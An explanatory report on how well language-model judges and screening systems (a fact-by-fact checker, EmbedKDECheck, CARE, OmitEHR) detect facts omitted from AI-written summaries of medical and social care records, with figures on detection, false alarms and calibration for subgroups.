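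The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 71.2%. The researchers also tested three of the models on texts with lines from Harry Potter inserted and nothing removed. On poems, all three scored nearly 99.5% at finding inserted lines, but at finding missing lines Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%.

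Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. The three models' scores on poems rose to 87.4%, 60.7% and 50.4%.

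This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a person too. Harry Potter text in the middle of a poem stands out even without the original, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at spotting deleted lines. A judge checking a care summary still has a harder job, because the summary rewords and reorders the whole record.

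*AbsenceBench* does not offer a ready-made remedy for summaries, because anyone who could mark the right place would already have found the omission. A second study, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), tested models on lists of acceptable answers outside medicine and found that inserted errors were six to seven times easier to detect than omitted answers. As Fox and colleagues describe the argument, a reviewer can only ask about candidates it can name. This suggests that a judge needs a list of the facts before it checks a summary for them.

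### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues built a checker that replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of narrower ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and another check re-examines any it called absent.
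4. The checker flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For Mrs Bell, the third step would include questions such as "Does the summary say that she skips meals because she cannot afford food?" The judge can answer this by searching the summary for a specific fact, so it no longer has to identify the missing food poverty without being prompted.

Across the full test set, this checker flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. It found 39.7% of critical omissions. It flagged none of the 57 notes that still contained a restatement of the omitted information. If those notes don't count as having an omission, its detection rate rises to 72 of 236, or 30.5%.

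Most of the fact-by-fact checker's gain over the plain judge came from giving a separate verdict on each fact, and the rest came from having the fact list. On the 151 pairs, the plain judge's ranking of omissions scored 0.57. This rose to 0.63 when the researchers put the fact list in its prompt but still asked for one overall score. A simpler version of the checker, which gave a verdict on every fact but no severity grades, reached 0.79.

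The GEPA prompt does the listing and checking in a single call. With its reasoning budget, it gave nearly all the complete notes 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored below 10. They ran it three times and took the majority verdict. It detected 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

The long prompt is more sensitive, but it gives only a score. The fact-by-fact checker gives the missing fact, a grade for it and the transcript passage that supports it. A social worker could use these to correct a summary in a minute. With only a score of 9 out of 10, she would have to compare the whole summary with the record. The grades should be read with some caution, because a physician who re-graded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag called only one critical at first, and six after considering more context, though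 all ten seemed clinically important.

A service that used the fact-by-fact checker would also need a faithfulness judge to catch invented content. The checker ranked only 66% of the additions and alterations correctly, because an invention doesn't remove any listed fact. The long prompt ranked 98% of them correctly.

### Why an average hides the missing fact

If a developer combined the separate verdicts into a coverage score and flagged any note below a threshold, each missing fact would lower the score by only 1/n, where n is the number of facts in the list. The lists here had about 38 facts, so a missing allergy would lower a note's score by about 2.6 percentage points, the same as a missing detail about when a cough began.

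Complete notes averaged 95.3% rather than 100%, a shortfall equivalent to nearly two missing facts. This was partly because the checker's list of facts didn't match the list the researchers had used to repair the notes. Notes with a planted omission averaged 92.9%, a difference too small to detect given how much the scores of complete notes varied.

Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same verdicts to detect the 131 omissions among the 151 pairs. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A threshold on the average score found 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about absent critical facts found 20.6%. The average would be even less useful for a long care file, because losing one of 200 facts would change it by only half a percentage point.

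The severity grades make the rule workable, because sound notes leave out many lesser facts. When the researchers widened the rule to include supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7%. A cruder checker, which listed about 62 facts and flagged a note if any was not fully covered, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

If a service checked 1,000 notes and 300 of them had an omission, the fact-by-fact rule would flag about 74 of those 300 (24.6%) and about 19 of the other 700 (2.7%).

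| | Fact-by-fact rule | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed notes flagged | 74 | 111 |
| Sound notes flagged | 19 | 43 |
| Flawed notes missed | 226 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 72% |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 25% | 22% |

Most of the flags would be worth reading, and staff would have to re-read only 93 or 154 notes. But a note that passed would be only slightly safer than an unchecked one. The chance that it had an omission would fall from 30% to 25% with the rule or 22% with the long prompt. Managers could do harm if they treated the absence of a flag as a sign that a note was complete.

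If all 300 flawed notes had lost a critical fact, the results would look better, with the rule finding about 119 of them and the long prompt about 177. Rarer omissions would make the results look worse. In the audit of AI scribes described earlier, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. At that rate, the rule would produce about 38 correct flags and 23 false ones, and the long prompt about 57 correct and 52 false.

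The false-alarm rate of 2.7% is also uncertain, because it comes from only three flags on 112 complete notes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, which would mean about 6 to 53 false alarms in the example with 700 sound notes.

Cost is a smaller concern for short notes. Fox and colleagues put the full fact-by-fact check at $0.45 a note and the long prompt at about $0.05, so checking a thousand notes would cost about $450 or $46. Running the long prompt three times for a majority verdict would presumably triple its cost. Care files would cost more because, as Lin and colleagues point out, repeatedly processing a full record becomes more expensive as the record grows.

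### Whether the test favours the remedy

These results may be circular. The researchers created the omissions by listing facts from transcripts, and their best checkers look for omissions in the same way. The fact-by-fact checker even wrote its lists with the same model that the researchers had used to build the test, so it may have done well because its lists resembled theirs.

Fox and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence in reply. The crude 62-fact checker used different prompts and a different model to write its lists, yet its coverage score correctly ranked 80% of the omissions among the 151 pairs, about the same as their own simpler version. The method for listing facts also recovered nearly all the facts that people wrote down for the same consultations. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact checker and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing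 which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the fact-by-fact checker on all ten.

The first reply is the most convincing because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts or on one model writing the lists. The physician's review is weaker evidence, because the physician was Fox, the study's lead author, and ten disagreements are too few to support strong conclusions about notes in general. None of the replies shows that independent clinicians would regard the planted omissions as faults in the notes, and the researchers say this is the main question they have not settled.

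They also have a commercial interest. They work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and they designed the fact-by-fact checker themselves. But they included the judge from their own production system and reported that it ranked omissions barely better than chance. They have released the planted-omission set, the judges' verdicts on it and the prompts, so other researchers can repeat the main analysis.

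The test used mock, simulated and invented consultations in English, not real patient records. Nobody has run the same experiment on care assessments or asylum interviews, where the important fact may be a hesitant remark rather than a drug or a dose. It is unclear whether a model would include such a remark on its list.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

One of the study's results weakens its claim about plain judges. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same prompts. The gap between the two kinds of error remained, with the better design ranking 0.96 of the additions and alterations correctly, compared with 0.68 of the omissions. But that design detected 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms, without a list of facts.

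When the researchers changed the threshold to flag any score below 10, this plain judge detected 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. It found more omissions than either of their recommended methods, and its false alarm rate was within their 10% limit. They warn that the threshold may not work on other notes. The long prompt's threshold may not either, because it also came from looking at scores, although they kept it fixed in later tests.

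The comparison is not entirely fair, because the GPT judge ran without reasoning and Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off. Even so, a service should not assume that a plain judge is useless because one model did badly. With Gemini, fact-by-fact checking still had a modest advantage. On the 151 pairs, at the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, it detected 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for the plain judge.

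*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a study from Johns Hopkins University, found similar weaknesses in judges of medical chatbots. The researchers tested three models as judges on two sets of answers to patients' questions. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Chance is again 0.50, and the results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

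More detailed instructions and worked examples made these judges flag more answers, but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The same happened with the clinical notes. But this task was different, because a chatbot's answer has no source record, so the judge had to know what good medical advice would include. Two of the three models were already old, and the third was the small version of GPT-5.

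In the same study, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main gap only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about exercising with weights. The clinician said the answer needed a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop and seek care. A language model made these comparisons, so the percentage is approximate. The low agreement is still a reason to ask judges what is missing, since a correct flag could send a reviewer to look for the wrong fact.

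Circularity can have a strong effect on scores. In one setting of that study, a judge's AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when it used the same clinician-written checklist that another model had used to produce the correct answers. The researchers excluded those results.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result in the other direction, from a study of chatbot replies about mental health. SAC3, an existing checking method, found none of the hallucinations but 16% of the omissions. This is weak evidence that omissions are easier to find, because 16% is very low and the replies had no source record to compare them with. The study's F1 scores are also hard to compare across error types, because F1 depends on how common the errors are, and omissions were nearly twice as common as hallucinations.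 When Hussain and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the same data, the best F1 was 0.72 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions.

### When the notes come from real products

Each test note had one planted omission, but a note from a commercial scribe may leave out several facts and get others wrong. Fox and colleagues therefore ran three of their judges on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had an omission that the audit had verified, and the other 174 had no verified fault of any kind. The consultations behind these notes were still mock or invented.

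| Judge | Planted omissions: detected | Planted omissions: false alarms | Scribe notes: detected | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact rule | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds that had worked on planted omissions no longer kept false alarms down. If a service ran the long prompt on 1,000 such notes, 300 of which had an omission, it would get about 255 correct flags and 309 false ones.

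Some of those false alarms were probably real omissions. The audit used a strict standard for counting omissions, so the notes it cleared could still be incomplete. The fact-by-fact checker found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each scribe note and 1.1 from each test note, although it looked for about the same number of facts in both. The real false-alarm rates are likely to be lower than the table shows, though by an unknown amount.

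The fact-by-fact checker's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it named apparently the same missing fact as the audit. The researchers matched the facts by comparing words, so the count of 34 is rough. But it is better evidence than a high score on planted omissions, because nobody chose these omissions in advance.

When Fox and colleagues lowered the long prompt's threshold to flag only scores below 8, it detected 32.2% of the verified omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They chose that threshold using the same notes they measured it on, so it may do worse on new notes. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products. A hospital that changed its scribe would have to set the threshold again, using notes from the new product that people had already checked for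 omissions.

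## Screening live summaries without an answer key

Fox and colleagues could score their checkers because they knew which fact they had deleted from each note. A service that summarises real files has no record of what each summary omits, and no reference summary to compare it with, because the model is writing the document that would serve as one. A screening system therefore has to work from the source record and the summary alone, and give a reviewer a list of passages that the summary may have left out.

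### Important and not covered

Recent screening systems split the record into sentences and assess whether each one is important and whether the summary covers it. An important sentence that the summary does not cover is a candidate omission. In the flawed summary of Mrs Bell's notes described earlier, the falls are important but covered, so a screening system should not flag them. The skipped meals are important and missing, so the system should flag them for the reviewer. If another summary left out the roadworks that delayed the social worker, the system should not flag them, because they are unimportant.

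To detect an omission, the system must recognise both that a sentence in the record is important and that the summary doesn't cover it. If its mistakes were independent, a system that recognises 90% of important sentences and 90% of gaps in coverage would find about 81% of omissions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

Checking a record sentence by sentence removes the need for the fact list used in fact-by-fact checking. Lin and colleagues chose sentences for their OmitEHR system because an ordinary program splits a record the same way every time, whereas a language model that extracts facts may drop or alter details. But one sentence can contain two facts, and if the summary mentions only one, the system has to classify the sentence as covered or not.

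### EmbedKDECheck: distance from the summary

French hospitals often cannot send patient records to an outside company's model because of privacy rules. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore designed EmbedKDECheck to run on an ordinary processor with 2.4 GB of memory and no language model. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, arranged so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Each word is in effect a point on a map, with "surgeon" close to "operation". The system works as follows:

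1. It turns every word in the record and the summary into a point on the map.
2. It simplifies the map to fewer dimensions, because the next step is slow and unreliable with many.
3. It estimates how densely the summary's words fill each part of the map. This technique, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped hill over each word and adds the hills together.
4. It scores each word in the record by how empty its part of the map is.
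5. It takes the highest score of any word as the score for the whole summary, and flags the summary if that score is above a threshold.

The score in step 4 is a ratio:

omission score = lowest density at any of the summary's own words ÷ density at the record's word

A score above 1 means the word lies in a sparser area than anything in the summary. In the researchers' example, a patient's report records a hepatectomy (an operation to remove part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, but the summary mentions only surgery. "Hepatectomy" and "infection" both fall in sparse areas, so they get high scores and the reviewer can see which topics are missing.

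To test the system, Oukelmoun and colleagues started with 50 anonymised surgical reports, changed the names, dates and places, and had GPT-4 write 15 variants of each. After they discarded the very short ones, 674 reports remained, with an average length of 353 words. GPT-4 then wrote two summaries of each report, one from the full text and one from a copy with about half the sentences removed at random. This gave 1,348 summaries, half of them with omissions. The researchers used 80% of the summaries to choose the settings and kept the rest for the final test.

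EmbedKDECheck detected 88% of the summaries with omissions, and 93% of its flags were right. Since half the test summaries were complete, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the complete ones. Two methods that prompted GPT-4 to reason about omissions caught 99% of the summaries with omissions, but only 68% of their flags were right, which implies that they wrongly flagged nearly half the complete summaries.

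These rates are much better than any checker achieved on planted omissions, but the task was much easier because a summary of half a report loses whole topics, while a planted omission may be a single line. Oukelmoun and colleagues removed so much because smaller cuts often produced minor omissions or none, and they acknowledge that the system may struggle with subtle omissions.

The larger problem is that EmbedKDECheck measures only coverage and, as Lin and colleagues point out, not clinical importance. In Mrs Bell's notes, "roadworks" is unusual and could easily get the highest score. Her remark that she sees no point in going on consists of everyday words, which probably lie close to other everyday words in the summary. Negation is another likely weakness, because "infection" has the same embedding whether or not "no" comes before it. Nobody has tested the system on remarks like hers,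 but its design gives little reason to expect it to catch them.

### CARE: two thresholds and a guarantee

*CARE*, which researchers at Stanford University and Google DeepMind released in June 2026, judges importance as well as coverage. It also comes with a statistical guarantee about how many omissions it will miss. It has three stages:

1. Before the service uses the system, a large model (GPT-5) goes through a sample of records and labels each sentence as important or not, and as covered by the machine-written summary or not. A human-written summary guides its labels for importance.
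2. For each new summary, a cheaper model (GPT-5-mini) grades every sentence in the record five times for importance and five times for coverage. The grades have three levels, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the system averages them.
3. The system surfaces a sentence, meaning that it shows it to the reviewer, if its importance score is at least τ and its non-coverage score (1 minus its coverage score) is at least γ.

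Low thresholds catch more omissions but give the reviewer more to read. To set them, the developers measured the share of a record's true omissions that the system fails to surface:

loss = |O ∖ S| ÷ |O|

Here O is the set of true omissions, S is the set of surfaced sentences, and O ∖ S is the set of omissions the reviewer never sees. If a summary has two omissions and the system surfaces one, the loss is 0.5. A summary with no omissions has a loss of 0.

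In the main tests, the target was at least a 95% chance that the chosen thresholds would miss, on average, no more than 15% of the omissions in a file. This assumes that the sample records are typical of the files the service will handle. In individual files, the thresholds can miss a much larger share.

The developers considered 441 pairs of thresholds, and the pair that looked best on the sample might have done so by luck. To guard against this, they fixed an order in advance, from the lowest thresholds to the highest, and tested whether the sample gave strong enough evidence that each pair met the target. They stopped at the first pair that failed. The guarantee holds for every pair that passed, so they could safely use whichever of those surfaced the fewest sentences.

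#### Why the thresholds need joint calibration

A coverage threshold added after calibrating the importance threshold alone can only remove sentences from the reviewer's list, and some of those sentences will be true omissions. Suppose a record has ten omissions and the importance threshold keeps nine, a loss of 10%. If the judge wrongly marks four of those nine as covered, the coverage threshold removes them. The reviewer then sees only five of the ten, a loss of 50%, although the importance threshold still meets its target.

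When *CARE* added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the 15% target on all five of its collections of records. Dropping the coverage threshold would keep the guarantee, but the reviewer would also have to read important sentences that the summary already covers. On medical consultations, that meant reading 57% of the transcript instead of 29%.

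#### Why the minimum is 19 records

A small sample cannot support the guarantee, even if the system misses nothing in it. If a system finds every omission in 85% of records and none in the other 15%, its average loss is 15%. The chance that a sample of n records includes none of the failures is 0.85ⁿ, which is 5.4% for 18 records and 4.6% for 19. A perfect result therefore gives 95% confidence that the true loss is below 15% only if the sample has at least 19 records. By the same calculation, a 5% target would need at least 59.

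With fewer than 19 labelled records, *CARE* surfaces the entire record, which meets the target but saves no time. Twenty-five are technically enough, but they save little time on the longest files. Those files averaged 358 sentences, and thresholds based on 25 labelled records surfaced about 330 of them, compared with 249 for thresholds based on 100. A service would probably want to label at least 50 to 100 records.

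### What the reviewer has to read

The developers repeated the test 100 times, each time randomly splitting the records into calibration and test sets. The average loss was between 2.0% and 10.4%, well within the target, and the system found 89% to 92% of all omissions, but the amount of reading varied far more.

| Type of record | Average sentences | Surfaced for review | Omissions found | Records with at least one omission not surfaced |
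|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 7.9 | 2.1 (26%) | 90.4% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52.0 | 15.2 (29%) | 88.7% | 12% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 115.3 | 71.4 (62%) | 89.5% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 122.4 (72%) | 92.1% | 56% |
| All notes from a hospital admission | 358.5 | 235.8 (66%) | 90.9% | 94% |

For a consultation, a reviewer can find most of the omissions by reading 15 sentences, which is worth the effort. For a full hospital admission, the reviewer would have to read two-thirds of the notes and would still not see every omission in 94% of cases, because these long records have so many omissions that missing 9% of them usually means missing several. About a fifth of the sentences shown to the reviewer from the admission notes repeated something the reviewer had already read, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next.

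*CARE* also flags unsupported statements, which take far less checking than omissions. On the discharge notes, the reviewer had to check an average of 2.3 summary sentences to catch 86% of the unsupported statements, but 71 sentences of the record to catch 90% of the omissions. Many of those 71 were false alarms. GPT-5 counted 279 omissions in a set of 16 discharge notes, or about 17 per note, so roughly one flagged sentence in five would have been a real omission.

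The choice of judge also affects how much a reviewer has to read. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, met the same target on consultations only by surfacing 84% of the transcript. A service that cannot send records to an outside provider might therefore get the guarantee but save almost no reading.

The guarantee covers omissions as GPT-5 labelled them. Two clinicians checked 15 consultations, too few for a precise estimate. The average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the target. A service could instead calibrate the system on its own practitioners' labels, though the two clinicians' results suggest that the choice of practitioner would matter.

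The loss also counts every omission equally. If a summary leaves out ten important facts and the system surfaces all but the risk of suicide, the loss is 10%, which is within the target. The method allows severity weights, but the developers used none because they had no clinically validated ones. For care files, a service could use the grades from its fact lists and require a much lower loss for critical facts than for supporting ones.

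### OmitEHR: learning importance from past summaries

A model that grades every sentence in a long record is slow and expensive. Lin and colleagues noticed that hospitals already have a large store of judgements about importance, in the summaries that clinicians wrote before language models became common. Their system, OmitEHR, learns from these summaries which sentences clinicians tend to use. (The team shares members with the one that built *CARE*.)

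The training data came from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one American academic hospital, whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's account of the stay. It labelled 5.9% of sentences as directly stated there, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. The researchers treated the first two groups as important. The labelling cost $678, about 14 cents per admission.

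They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels without seeing the clinician's summary. For each sentence it uses the wording, the surrounding sentences and several features of the notes, including the title of the note, the section heading, the date within the stay, and how often the sentence recurs. At the hospital, the system takes these steps:

1. It ranks all the sentences in a new record by predicted importance.
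2. It removes exact duplicates and keeps the top 100.
3. A language model compares those 100 with the new summary.
4. The system lists those that the summary does not cover, in order of importance.

The language model never checks more than 100 sentences, so the cost of screening hardly grows with the length of the record. Screening a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the model. Having the same language model score every sentence for importance cost about six times as much.

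The limit of 100 also restricts what the system can find. The test records averaged nearly 600 sentences, of which 37% counted as important, so the list usually has no room for them all. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of a record's important sentences. The other 48% never reached the coverage check, so the reviewer would not find out if the summary left them out. For the narrower group of facts that clinicians had stated directly, a version of the model trained only on those facts did better, placing 79% in its top 100. A service could raise the limit, but this would require more checks and probably more reading.

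OmitEHR may also miss facts that a summary has softened. It lists a sentence only if nothing in the summary corresponds to it, and it counts an indirect mention as coverage. In a sample of 25 summaries, a quarter of the top 100 sentences were mentioned only indirectly, and the system dropped them all. Some of these were surely harmless, but indirect mentions include statements that are broader than the original or have different timing. If Mrs Bell's summary said that she had "a history of falls", OmitEHR could treat her two recent falls in the bath as covered. *CARE* is stricter. On its consultations and hospital notes, it usually set the coverage threshold so low that one grade of "partial" out of five was enough to keep an important sentence on the list.

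#### The blinded review

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. Both systems took their top 100 sentences and used the same model to check coverage. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had produced them.

| | OmitEHR | Language model scoring every sentence |
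|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from its later suggestions, which remained useful while the other system's got worse. On their top suggestions alone, the two systems did about equally well. When clinicians rejected a suggestion, it was usually because the fact was not important enough.

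The review measured precision, the share of suggestions that were real omissions. For OmitEHR, this was 56% if at least one of the two clinicians had to confirm an omission and 28% if both did. The review did not measure recall, the share of all real omissions that the system found, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission, which was not feasible. It therefore cannot show whether a summary with 6 confirmed omissions had 8 in total or 40.

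The reviewers also saw a short explanation of each candidate, written by a language model, which may have made some candidates seem more important. The rival pipeline imitated *CARE*'s method of judging importance but not its calibrated thresholds, so the result does not show that OmitEHR is better than *CARE*.

### Why an average guarantee may not protect a group

*CARE* states that its guarantee applies to the average across files and not to subgroups, which matters for anyone whose file is unusual. Suppose that one asylum interview in ten takes place through an interpreter, and that the system misses 8% of omissions in the other interviews but 70% in the interpreted ones. The average loss would be 14.2% (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 70), so the service could truthfully report that the system met its 15% target.

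*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) found gaps of this kind in a related task. Two small language models wrote biographies of 8,541 public figures, and similar statistical methods then removed doubtful claims until a chosen share of the biographies contained no errors. Across all the biographies, the methods came very close to their targets. But when the people were divided into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex, the results were off target by as much as 10 percentage points for the average group. The experiment tested for false claims, not omissions, and the models are old, but the weakness comes from using an average, not from the particular models.

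A smaller comparison had the same outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard method calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks met its target overall, but only a version that adapted to each question came close to it in both categories.

No method can repair this completely. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible with a limited sample without strong assumptions. A guarantee for groups named in advance is more realistic. One of Liu and Wu's methods starts with a single threshold for everyone, finds the group with the largest error after accounting for group size, adjusts that group's threshold, and repeats. This reduced errors within groups without spoiling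 the overall result.

For a care service, the simplest equivalent would be to calibrate the system separately for each group. With a 15% target and 95% confidence, this requires at least 19 labelled records per group, and in practice several times as many. The service would also have to record who belongs to each group, and a group that nobody thought to name would get no protection. If a group has too few files, such as those of people who used an interpreter, it would be safer to have someone read them in full than to rely on a threshold based on everyone else's.

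### When past summaries left out the same facts

OmitEHR has a different weakness because it may treat a fact as unimportant if clinicians habitually left it out, much as a model can learn to leave out pending tests. OmitEHR would then pass a summary that omits the same fact. No study has tested whether this happens with facts about hardship or care needs, so what follows is an inference from what clinicians have written in the past.

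In *The quality of communication about older patients between hospital physicians and general practitioners*, Garåsen and Johnsen (2007) had panels of doctors and nurses assess 100 discharge letters for patients aged 75 or over at a Norwegian hospital. The panels gave high marks to the description of the patient's medical situation in 96% of letters, of the need for home care in 31%, and of the patient's social network in 20%. The panels did not agree closely about what made a good description of social circumstances, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

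The letters date from 2002, and practice may have improved since. But *Stroke follow-up in primary care* found a similar imbalance in 54 discharge summaries for stroke patients. Nearly all (98%) described treatment and investigations, 63% described how well the patient could function, and 31% included assessments by the wider team of professionals. A model trained on documents like these could learn to include scan results but leave out details of home life, such as an empty fridge.

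OmitEHR might make this worse because its features include the title of each note. If the doctors who wrote the past summaries rarely drew on social work notes, the model could learn to rank everything in those notes low, including a disclosure of abuse. *Topic modeling on clinical social work notes for exploring social determinants of health factors* found that these notes hold detailed information about patients' circumstances that is often recorded only as free text.

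The blinded review would not have revealed such a bias, because the clinicians judged only the sentences the systems had ranked highly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may not capture all the important information. They used the summaries as evidence of what clinicians considered worth including. This is reasonable for an account of medical treatment, but it is a doubtful guide to what a care manager needs.

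*CARE* has a milder form of the same problem, since its importance labels also depend on a human-written summary. But its judge uses a written definition of importance, so a local authority could add the ten care outcomes and any sign of danger to that definition, relabel its sample, and recalibrate. With OmitEHR, it would have to correct the training labels for thousands of files. An easier safeguard would be to check every file for certain kinds of fact, whatever their rank, such as lack of food, thoughts of suicide, and threats from another person.

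### Choosing a system

All three systems come from hospitals, and nobody has tested any of them on care assessments, asylum interviews or safeguarding referrals. A service would have to test its chosen system on its own files before using it.

| | EmbedKDECheck | CARE | OmitEHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suitable records | Short reports | Short or medium-length records | Long records |
| Preparation | Embeddings suited to the field, and example summaries for setting the threshold | At least 19 labelled records, preferably 50 to 100 or more | Thousands of past records with professionals' summaries |
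| What the reviewer reads | Flagged summaries, with the words that raised the score | 26–72% of the record | A ranked list, such as the top ten sentences |
| Main risk | It ignores importance | It may fail for some groups | It may repeat old habits |

For a single consultation or home visit, *CARE* is the most attractive of the three if practitioners can label enough examples and have time to read about a third of the notes. It cost about three cents per consultation and, in a small trial, alerted clinicians to more omissions without lengthening their reviews. But if the practitioner checking the summary also wrote the notes, rereading all of them may be just as quick.

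EmbedKDECheck suits services that cannot send records off site and have no powerful model of their own. Developers can easily produce the labelled data it needs by deleting sentences from records to make flawed summaries, as Oukelmoun and colleagues did. It could catch a summary that has lost a whole section, perhaps because the file was too long for the model, but a pass is not good evidence that the summary still mentions a particular risk.

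Long files are the hardest to screen. A manager with five minutes cannot read two-thirds of a twenty-year care file, but could read ten sentences selected by OmitEHR and might find five or six real omissions among them. Few local authorities are likely to have thousands of files with good summaries to train such a model on, and one trained on hospital summaries would reflect hospital priorities. Until someone builds a version for social care, an authority could write a fixed list of dangers, have a language model search the whole file for each one, and ask a practitioner to confirm that the summary mentions every danger found.

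## Testing whether hardship and distress are dropped more than other facts

Searching every file for a fixed list of dangers takes staff time, and is most worthwhile if summaries omit those facts more often than others. To test this, a reviewer has to sort the facts by subject and calculate the share kept for each. An overall coverage score is not enough, because if a model keeps 80% of the facts in a set of care files, the missing 20% could be spread across all subjects or be mostly about debt, despair and fear of a relative.

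### Setting up the test

The reviewer starts with graded fact lists for a large set of records and labels every fact by kind before anyone reads the summaries. Six kinds cover most of what a care file contains. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Money and housing | He is two months behind with the rent |
| Physical health | He has lost a stone since the summer |
| Distress and suicidal thoughts | He says his family would be better off without him |
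| Abuse | His son keeps his bank card and shouts when he asks for it |
| Caring responsibilities | He looks after his wife, who has dementia |
| Administrative detail | The next visit is on 4 March |

Some facts fit two kinds. Mrs Bell skips meals because she cannot afford food, which concerns both her health and her money. The reviewer needs a written rule for these cases, such as labelling a fact by its cause, and a second person should label a sample independently. If the two people often disagree, a difference in omission rates between kinds could come from the labelling.

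The next step is to match facts on severity. A good summary leaves out most administrative details because they are peripheral, so the test should compare critical facts about hardship and distress with other critical facts. Practitioners should set or check the severity grades, because a model that gives too little weight to hardship in its summaries would probably grade it too low as well.

For each kind and grade, the reviewer then calculates:

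share kept = facts the summary conveys in full ÷ facts listed

The reviewer should count softened facts separately.

Estimates for rare kinds of fact are imprecise. If the records contain only 20 critical facts about abuse and the summaries keep 15, the share kept is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because facts from the same file tend to be kept or dropped together.

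The reviewer can compare facts that differ in little but their subject by adding them to records. She writes one critical fact about abuse and one about physical health, similar in length and directness, then makes two versions of the same record with a different fact inserted at the same point in each. The model summarises both versions, and she repeats the comparison over a few hundred records. However, an inserted sentence may be blunter than anything a frightened person would say.

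### A gap that repetition explains

Suppose a council lists 600 hardship facts and 600 clinical facts of equal severity. Its summaries include 72% of the hardship facts and 84% of the clinical ones, so the model appears more likely to drop a fact when it concerns hardship. A reviewer then separates the facts that appear once in the record from those that are repeated.

| | Hardship facts kept | Clinical facts kept |
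|---|---|---|
| Stated once | 340 of 500 (68%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |
| Repeated | 92 of 100 (92%) | 368 of 400 (92%) |
| All | 432 of 600 (72%) | 504 of 600 (84%) |

Among facts stated once, the model keeps the same share of hardship facts as clinical facts, and the same is true among repeated facts. The gap of 12 percentage points arises only because most of the hardship facts appear once, while most of the clinical facts appear several times. This could easily happen in a real file, where staff copy a diagnosis from note to note but may record rent arrears only at the visit when the person mentions them. Repetition is a confounder here because it is related to both the kind of fact and the chance that the model keeps it.

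The readers of these summaries still lose 168 hardship facts and 96 clinical ones. A manager who isn't told about rent arrears lacks that information whether or not the model would also have dropped a rash mentioned only once. The council should therefore report both the overall gap, which describes what readers lose, and the matched comparison, which helps with choosing a remedy. In this example, a second pass that looks for important facts stated only once would be better than warning the model about poverty.

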